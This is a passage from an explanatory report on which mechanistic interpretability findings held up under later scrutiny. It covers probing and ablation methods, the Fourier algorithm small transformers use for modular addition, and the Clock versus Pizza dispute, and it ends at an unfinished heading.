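# Which independently produced interpretability findings survived later scrutiny

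## The five findings, who produced them, and how such findings are tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure. Training then adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the network's outputs, but nobody writes down the method that the finished weights carry out. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interpretability researchers try to recover the method after training, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code.

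Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who used it in 2020 for work on image-recognition networks. The community that formed around it soon moved to language models. Many members came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, and worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops, but rarely in academic venues. A claim could therefore become common knowledge before a reviewer or rival team had tried to refute it.

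Researchers have since tested five findings from those years enough to judge them. The findings concern a method that small networks use for modular addition, the attention heads known as induction heads, the representation of the board inside a network that plays Othello, the vocabulary entries known as glitch tokens, and the features that sparse autoencoders extract from language models.

### How a transformer turns tokens into predictions

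All five findings concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or, in toy experiments, numbers and game moves, and predicts a token. A lookup table first replaces each input token with its embedding, a vector of numbers. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position in the sequence. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it.

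Attention heads move information between positions. From the stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. The better the query at one position matches the key at an earlier position, the larger the share of the earlier position's value that the head copies across. The other main component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a set of neurons that apply a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step between layers, the whole computation is a sum, as Barez and colleagues write it:

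final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score, or logit, per possible output token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum of the components' outputs and the unembedding only multiplies and adds, researchers can split any logit into the share that each component contributed to see which head or MLP pushed the model towards an answer. The components themselves are less simple, and most disputes over the five findings concern what happens inside them.

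*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), studies a very small transformer that performs modular addition. The network takes two whole numbers below 113 and an equals sign, and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 yields 7. It has embeddings of 128 numbers, a single layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and an unembedding that produces 113 logits, one per possible answer. The Othello network is larger, with eight layers of eight heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers and 60 tokens, one for every square on which a player can place a disc.

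### What the five findings were and who produced them

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), 26 authors at the company Anthropic, published the oldest of the five findings that March in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They described attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They also argued, on evidence they called "preliminary and indirect", that these heads might account for most in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task by using the text in its prompt.

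In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that their small transformers, trained on modular addition, place numbers on circles and add them using trigonometric identities. Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith listed themselves as independent researchers, while Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt listed the University of California, Berkeley, as their affiliation.

In February 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, working in the SERI-MATS training programme for newcomers to AI safety research, described tokens (strings in a model's vocabulary) that OpenAI's GPT models could not repeat when asked. They suspected these tokens had hardly appeared in the training data.

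Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the Othello network on sequences of legal moves and found that they could recover the board state from its activations, but only with a non-linear classifier. In 2023, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that a linear classifier is enough if it predicts whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether the disc is black or white.

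Finally, in September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a model's activations from a few units in a large dictionary. They reported that these units, or latents, are easier to interpret than the directions other methods find. The researchers were affiliated with EleutherAI, MATS (the later name of SERI-MATS), the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research.

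Only the glitch tokens and the linear Othello result are independent work in the strict sense. Nanda produced the Othello result in about 20 hours over a weekend. Nanda had by then started an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which Wikipedia's article *Mechanistic interpretability* dates to February 2023, but the write-up includes a disclaimer that it is a personal project and does not represent the employer's work. The modular-addition and sparse-autoencoder papers came from mixed groups of independent researchers, a university and small organisations, and neither paper lists a large AI company among its affiliations. Induction heads came from Anthropic, so only the replication of that finding by others can be independent.

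Findings from independent laboratories also had researchers in common. Nanda was a core contributor to the induction-heads paper, first author of the modular-addition paper and sole author of the Othello write-up. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then tested the Othello result more systematically, but Martin Wattenberg of Harvard had also worked on the original Othello study. This overlap does not make the results wrong, but confirmation from a team with no share in the original claim deserves more weight than further confirmation from this group.

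The five findings also differ in how much they were meant to explain. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes inside the network, while the broad technical use covers any description of activations or weights. The two cultural uses refer to people, either the community that formed around Olah's term or everyone who works on interpretability. All five findings fit the community sense, but a list of strings that a model cannot repeat hardly describes a causal mechanism. Some researchers have a stricter standard and want a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads fall short of this standard, because a full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier token to predicting the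 next.

### Probes, ablations and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a known property out of a model's activations. For the Othello network, the property is the state of each square. A linear probe multiplies the 512 numbers of the residual stream by a matrix to get three scores per square. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can use.

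A powerful probe may be accurate even when the model doesn't represent what the probe finds. In Nanda's extreme example, a strong enough network used as the probe could extract the list of moves from the activations and then work out the board itself, even if the model never represented a board. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by running the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many badly designed probing experiments appeared to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information found, which could be a by-product of some other calculation.

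Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a component. Researchers switch the component off, or replace its output with an average, and measure how the model's performance changes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a proposal for testing interpretability claims, describes two versions of the test. Researchers can remove the parts that are important according to an explanation and check that performance suffers, or remove the rest and check that it does not. Nanda and colleagues did both in their modular-addition paper. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the few wave frequencies that, on their account, carry the calculation, and performance improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across 34 transformers.

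Few networks give such clean results, because other components may make up for a missing one. For example, a model should complete "After Ruth and Omar sat down, Ruth passed the salt to" with "Omar". In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding such circuits, also lists "backup name-mover" heads among the known parts, and these take over when the ordinary ones fail. Ablating only the name-movers might therefore change little, so an ablation that does no harm is weak evidence that a component is idle. Nanda noticed signs of the same compensation in the Othello network, where the last MLP lowered one logit, but lowered it less after a change to an earlier part of the model.

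In an intervention, researchers change an activation on purpose and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. One common form is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, copies a single component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and sees how much of the right behaviour returns. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the score as a difference:

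effect of component *k* = F(corrupted run with *k* restored) − F(corrupted run)

where F measures performance, for example by the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Nanda and colleagues used a still simpler intervention on the Othello network. They added a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream, so as to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

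The edit may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself, where its output is weak evidence of how it normally works. Li and colleagues had altered the model's internal Othello board by gradient descent, an automatic search in small steps, until their probe's output matched the board they wanted. Nanda distrusted such a powerful method for this reason, but still considered the experiment strong evidence because the network went on to produce moves that were legal on the edited board. Patching has the same weakness. Lan and colleagues warn that a badly chosen corrupted prompt can produce spurious effects, and that measuring logits rather than probabilities can change which components look important.

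The field now relies mainly on interventions to test its claims. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a proposed algorithm matches the network's internal computation from the claim that certain heads, neurons or connections contribute to a behaviour. These claims are easy to confuse. Knocking out a head can show that copying depends on it, but cannot by itself show which algorithm the head carries out.

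### Held, refined and overturned

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, count a mechanistic explanation as valid only if, among other conditions, it yields testable predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise calls for claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Similarly, this report says a claim has *held* if, as first stated, it passed later tests that could have shown it false. Wide citation does not count as evidence that a claim held. A claim is *refined* if later researchers reproduced the core effect but had to change the claim's scope, mechanism or wording. It is *overturned* if later evidence contradicts it.

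A claim can also lose its supporting evidence without being refuted. Suppose someone showed that a probe had worked out the Othello board by itself. The original evidence for a board inside the network would be gone, but the network might still contain one, and it would take a further test to find out. Disagreement between two papers may not settle the matter either. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that each was partly right and that the two were hard to compare because their methods differed.

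A finding usually combines several claims, and the evidence for them is rarely equally strong. For small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal, both for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and for the claim that they account for most of it. For large models they rated the evidence for both claims as medium, and for the second claim it was only correlational. A later experiment could therefore confirm the copying behaviour in every model and still refute the larger thesis about in-context learning.

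Claims also differ in how broadly they apply. Researchers study particular trained networks but want to generalize to others, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies doing so. Two models might share a mechanism in that some component does the same job in both. The mechanism might also develop at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar neighbours, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A match in one of these respects does not guarantee a match in the others.

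Trott tested this on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, which induction heads rely on. The test used open language models from the Pythia family in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seed. In nearly all the runs, the attention pattern emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. It appeared earlier and grew stronger in the larger models. The position of the heads varied much more. Trott notes that an attention pattern does not prove what a head is for, but the results suggest that a claim about when such heads form may carry over from one model to the next even if a claim about which layer holds them does not.

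## How a small network adds on a circle: the Fourier algorithm

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, except that the count starts again at a chosen number, called the modulus, instead of at twelve. A small network trained on only some of the possible sums usually memorises them first and does badly on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, its accuracy on unseen sums climbs quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several small algorithmic tasks.

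*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a forum post by Nanda and Lieberum from August 2022, gave the first public account of what such a network computes. A fuller paper by Nanda and colleagues followed in 2023. They trained their transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers below 113. The network memorised these pairs after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but generalised to the others only after about 10,000.

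### The algorithm

The proposed algorithm places numbers on a circle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, it places the number *a* at the angle w·*a*, where w = 2πk/P, so the point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn doesn't change a point's position, just as adding a multiple of P doesn't change the result of modular addition.

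The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The last matrices then give every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

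Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, which the network can store in its weights, so scoring takes only addition and multiplication by constants. The middle step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which no purely linear layer can do.

With modulus 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 1. The number 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 has (−0.22, −0.97). The identities turn these into (0.62, 0.78), the position of 1. The score for *c* = 1 is therefore 0.62² + 0.78², or 1 before rounding. Its neighbours on the circle, 0 and 2, each score 0.62, and the other candidates score below zero.

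The network picks the right answer, but its lead over the runner-up is only 0.38. Further frequencies widen it:

| Candidate *c* | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Every wave peaks at the correct answer, but each has its second-highest value at a different place, so a wrong answer that scores high on one wave is pulled down by others. With modulus 113, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer from the wrong ones, because whichever frequency was used, some wrong answer would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1. For k = 14, that wrong answer is 8 away from the right one, where the wave for k = 35 is at −0.99. With equal weight on each of the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues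 found in their main network, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one 2.59, a lead of 2.41, compared with less than 0.01 for a single wave five times as tall.

### The original evidence

A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves and measures the strength of each. Modulus 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues transformed the embedding, only six had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the same five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

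This regularity suggests, but doesn't show, that the network computes with these waves. The next check was whether the neurons' combined activity along the ten directions had the predicted form. In each direction, a single term, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance. A sum of five cosines, with only their weights adjustable, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits across all 1.4 million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*.

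Most individual neurons also fitted the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula combining products of sines and cosines at one frequency with simpler terms explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activity. Replacing these neurons' activity with the values from the formulas raised the network's loss, its average penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer, by only 3 per cent.

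The strongest evidence came from the ablations. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activity halved the loss on unseen sums. Deleting only those ten raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that pure guessing would give. Replacing the network's real computation with the trigonometric formula made the network slightly better, whereas a formula that merely resembled that computation should have made it worse. This suggests that most of what the formula leaves out is noise.

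Knowing the algorithm also let the team trace when the circuit had formed during training, using two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while visible performance jumps. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are removed. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training sums without using the key frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its visible performance barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was already starting to use the circular algorithm instead of memory for the training sums. Test performance jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised solution disappeared.

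Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every training step, seems to drive the shift from memorising to the circular algorithm. Memorising thousands of sums takes larger weights than the algorithm does, so weight decay pushes the network towards the algorithm once it works. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never grokked. Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs generalised at once, while those trained on 20 per cent or less had not generalised after 40,000 passes through the training data.

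The progress measures have a practical weakness. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies in advance, because it tries all 56 and takes the largest excluded loss. That version still works only for this task, and they could not predict when a network would grok.

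### Other seeds and other architectures

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies, which varied between networks. Two-layer transformers and networks trained on the moduli 53 and 109 gave similar results. The team concluded that every network that generalised after training with weight decay had learned some variation of the algorithm.

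Nanda and colleagues also reported some poor fits. In a network trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, they found just two key frequencies, and the sum of cosines explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not have sparse embeddings, and the cosines explained 71 to 74 per cent of the variance at the lowest dropout rate. Nanda and colleagues suspected that these networks needed longer training and more redundancy.

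The core finding has held up well outside transformers. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), the appearance of grokking in plain networks soon ruled out some researchers' speculation that it was a product of the transformer architecture. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23. Every neuron settled on a single frequency, and its weights followed a cosine curve almost exactly. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) describes a 48-layer transformer trained on four operations modulo 97, in which the weights also concentrated on particular frequencies as the network generalised.

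The structure also appears in networks that answer with images. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) represented numbers with pictures of handwritten letters. They trained a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise, to generate the letter for the sum. When each number had one fixed picture, the model grokked, and its activations contained the products that the two trigonometric identities require. Neither this group nor the group around He shares an author with the 2023 paper, so their results count as independent support.

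*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that networks trained on modular multiplication can also rely on a few key frequencies. Earlier researchers had found that such networks used all frequencies, but they had put the numbers in the wrong order. For a prime modulus, every number except zero is a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3 is 3¹ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁶. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 had four key frequencies, and 96.9 per cent of its neurons responded mainly to one frequency. In the usual order, no neuron did. The pattern appeared in about 80 per cent of the random seeds.

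This trick fails when the modulus is not prime, because some numbers have no inverse. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied multiplication modulo 165 (3 × 5 × 11). It found that the network sorts numbers into classes according to the factors they share with 165, and that sparse Fourier patterns remain within the larger classes.

### Why training leads to waves

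The 2023 evidence showed what the networks had learned, but not why training should lead there. One answer comes from the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied which network with one hidden layer has the largest margin when the total size of its weights is fixed. They proved that, given enough neurons, each neuron in this network uses exactly one frequency and the neurons together cover every frequency. By their bound, 448 neurons are enough for two inputs and modulus 113. The proof extends an earlier one from sums of two numbers to sums of any length.

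The theorem relies on an unusual measure of weight size and on neurons that, unlike ordinary ones, raise their input to a power. It also describes the best solution without showing that training will find it. He et al. studied training and proved that the frequencies in a neuron's random starting weights compete. The one that starts out strongest, with its input and output waves best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. This would explain why the key frequencies change with the random seed. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a related account, in which a network learns the frequencies in its input encoding one after another, starting with the strongest.

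These results require one change to the 2023 description. The transformers used a handful of the 56 available frequencies, but the networks trained by He and colleagues used all 11 that modulus 23 allows, as the margin theorem predicts for wide networks. Single-frequency neurons therefore seem to be the general pattern, but whether a network uses only a few key frequencies depends on its architecture and training.

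Researchers agree less about the cause of the delay. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that needs less weight for the same performance. Its successful predictions include "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on too little data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) lists other factors, including the size of the starting weights and oscillations in the loss before the jump. Nanda and colleagues had seen such oscillations too, but many of their one-layer networks grokked without them. The 2026 study also cites a result that amplifying the slowly varying part of the weight updates makes grokking happen more than 50 times sooner.

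### Where the change takes place

*Where Grokking Happens* (Yang, September 2026) examined which parts of a transformer change their role when it generalises. Yang trained transformers with two blocks, each consisting of attention heads and an MLP, on addition modulo 47, and compared each network just before and just after it generalised. Each had a control network that started from the same weights but was trained on too few sums to generalise. Yang subtracted the control's changes, which removed the effects of longer training alone.

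Yang measured each component's contribution by switching the components off in every possible combination and averaging the difference each one made. The embedding, attention and MLPs all became more useful on unseen sums, by 0.99, 1.01 and 0.85 bits per sum respectively, out of the 5.55 bits that separate guessing from certainty. In all 12 networks, attention already contributed more to the training sums than the MLPs did at the point of memorisation. These measurements contradicted another team's prediction that MLPs memorise first and attention becomes more important later.

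The content of the signals did change. In the attention heads of the first block, products of waves at a few frequencies accounted for 67 to 92 per cent of the gain, depending on how Yang switched components off. Yang then traced how these waves affect the answer. The first prediction failed, but the measurements suggested that the effect passed through the second block's MLP, and a new test on 12 networks with other seeds confirmed this. The MLP carried 2.64 bits of an effect of about 2.77 bits.

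These results agree with the gradual change that Nanda and colleagues had inferred from the logits, and indicate that the change spreads over the whole network. But they come from small transformers, and switching components off can create unnatural internal states. Yang also points out that finding that the MLP is on the main route does not show what operation it performs.

### The multiplication step

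The 2023 paper has the same gap, although its abstract claims to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues explained only part of the multiplication. An attention head multiplies the values it copies by weights, and both depend on the input. Two of the four heads in the main network produced products of waves this way, one at k = 35 and the other at k = 52. The other two heads only amplified the embedding, so the MLP seems to compute the products at the remaining three frequencies.

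The MLP's neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so they don't multiply their inputs together. The fitted formulas show that the activity of most neurons looks like a product of waves, and the ablations show that the network depends on this part of the activity. Neither result explains how hundreds of ReLUs add up to a clean product. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism explicitly, arguing that describing the MLP by running it on every possible input gives no understanding of how it works inside. Lawrence Chan co-wrote both this paper and the 2023 one.

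Multiplication is easier to explain for neurons that square their input, which He and colleagues used in their proofs. Suppose a neuron receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ), where φ is a shift, or phase, that differs from neuron to neuron. Its square contains the term

2·cos(wa+φ)·cos(wb+φ) = cos(w(a+b)+2φ) + cos(w(a−b))

The first term on the right is the wanted wave, with its phase doubled. He and colleagues found the matching pattern in their trained ReLU networks, where the phase of each neuron's output weights was twice that of its input weights. Because the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted cos(w(a−b)) cancels when the network adds up its neurons. The squares of the two separate cosines still leave bumps in the scores at *c* = 2a and *c* = 2b, half as high as the main peak, but the right answer still scores highest.

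This derivation does not carry over directly to the 2023 transformer, which has ReLU neurons and attention that varies with the input. Yip and colleagues explained a ReLU layer, but in transformers with constant attention. Those transformers learn a different algorithm, called Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

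## The Pizza variant and the dispute over whether networks learn one algorithm or several

Neel Nanda and colleagues had concluded that every network they trained with weight decay adds numbers by adding angles. Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that some networks place numbers on the same kind of circle but combine them differently. They called the angle-adding method Clock and the new one Pizza. If they were right, two networks could learn different methods for the same task from the same data. That would count against universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar data learn similar internal mechanisms.

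"The Clock and the Pizza" compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A's attention weights were fixed at the same value for every position and input. Heads with fixed weights can only add embeddings together, so attention in Model A can't compute the product of the two inputs that the Clock algorithm needs.

### How averaging can replace adding angles

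Pizza starts like Clock, with each number *a* at the angle w·*a* on a circle. The network then averages the two points, which gives a midpoint with the coordinates

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, or exactly opposite, so all pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. A midpoint's distance from the centre depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza, which gives the variant its name.

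To get from half the sum to the whole sum, the network has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues' simplest recipe uses absolute values: |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t. The same recipe on axes turned by 45 degrees gives sin 2t. Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between a midpoint and its mirror image across the centre. A ReLU layer can do this easily, because |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The score for a candidate answer *c* is then approximately

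|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the Clock score, and the first is left over from the averaging.

With modulus 7 and k = 1, the midpoint of the points for 3 and 5 is (−0.56, −0.27). It lies in the direction of 4, which is half of 8, and doubling its angle gives the direction of 8, which is the same as that of 1. But the midpoint is only 0.62 from the centre, so the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1. This score is 1 for (3, 3), whose midpoint is on the circle, and 0.22 for (0, 3), whose points are almost opposite each other. A single Clock wave gives the right answer a lead of 0.38 over the next-highest-scoring answers for every pair. With a single Pizza wave, the lead falls to 0.23 for (3, 5) and 0.08 for (0, 3).

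A taller wave would not help, because it would amplify any noise in the midpoint too. A second frequency does help, because it arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle, and pairs that were nearly opposite move closer together. For modulus 7 the factors are:

| Difference between *a* and *b* | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
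| 2 or 5 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

With all three frequencies, the right answer for (0, 3) scores 1.75 and the best wrong one scores 0.22. With only one frequency, a Pizza network could barely distinguish the sums of some pairs, and with an even modulus it could not distinguish them at all. On a twelve-hour clock face, for example, the pairs (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9) have different sums, but the midpoint of each pair is at the centre, so the network would treat them all the same.

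Zhong and colleagues checked this by cutting the embeddings down to a few circles. With one circle, Model A got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. Model B reached 100 per cent with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. When they isolated single circles in Model A, the Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. This is good evidence for Pizza in Model A, because the older Clock formula could have fitted better but did not.

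Model A also had three weaker companion circles, on which pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circles sit close together. Zhong and colleagues suspected that the companion circles form early in training to compensate for Pizza's weakness on these pairs, and become less important later. On their own, the companion circles gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy.

### Two measures, and what moves a network from one method to the other

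Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to sort networks automatically. One, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two input embeddings. Each gradient is the direction of change in an embedding that raises the logit fastest. Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients are the same and the measure is 1. Under the Clock formula, the gradient for *a* points towards the position of c−b and the gradient for *b* towards c−a, and their similarity averages zero over all pairs. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B 0.33, so Model B is far from Pizza but not a perfect Clock.

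Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. It is the average spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference explains almost all the variation, as in Pizza. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues regarded values below 0.4 as typical of Pizza and higher values as typical of Clock.

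They then varied the attention rate, which mixes the learned attention weights with constant ones. A rate of 0 gives Model A's architecture and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. At a width of 128, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the rate rose, and wider networks switched at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number. After several tries, they found a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention at width 1,024. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, though it later faded. These findings suggest that networks may use averaging even when their attention allows multiplication.

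Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later study. Their test for circularity was strict, so some of the networks it rejected may have had nearly circular embeddings.

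These results narrow the 2023 claim. Waves and circles remain common, but a network can generalise without using multiplication to add the angles. The main network studied in 2023 itself used a mixture of methods, since its attention heads produced products at only two of its five key frequencies. The results are harder to reconcile with universality, because changing a network's width or attention was enough to change the method it learned from identical data.

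### The MLP as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues knew that Model A's MLP doubles the angle because they had run it on every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how a layer of ReLUs can do this. They trained transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59 and closely studied one, which had 512 neurons and four key frequencies.

Each neuron in this network receives mainly one frequency, with its own phase φ. Apart from the factor that depends on a−b, it computes ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)), and it contributes to the logit of *c* in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. As the phases are spread around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve:

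∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The method is the familiar one of estimating an area by cutting it into strips. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the curve is read off, which gives the height, and its weights determine the width.

In the main network, the rectangles missed the true area by 3 to 5 per cent. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error of 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, using the weights alone and without running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs. The limit is loose, and they say they don't fully understand why the real error is so much smaller. But any limit below 100 per cent shows that the account captures something about the weights, which a good fit to the outputs would not show.

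The pattern was common but not universal. In 100 of 151 networks with different random seeds, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. In those 100 networks, the integration error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the key frequencies.

Yip and colleagues also ran into a puzzle. Their main network had constant attention and should have been a clear Pizza. Yet the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. They solved the puzzle by splitting each ReLU into two parts, x/2 and |x|/2. The logits from the absolute-value part alone fitted the Pizza formula, at 99 per cent. The rest of the explanation lies in a weaker wave that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

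−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

This term raises the right answer's score for nearly opposite pairs, where Pizza is weakest, and lowers it for close pairs, where Pizza is strongest, so the scores become more even and look more like Clock's. A network's outputs can therefore look like Clock's even when its MLP works by Pizza. Zhong and colleagues had derived a term of the same form for their companion circles. They also removed the doubled frequency when they isolated one circle at a time, which may be why Model A looked like such a pure Pizza.

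### One abstract algorithm

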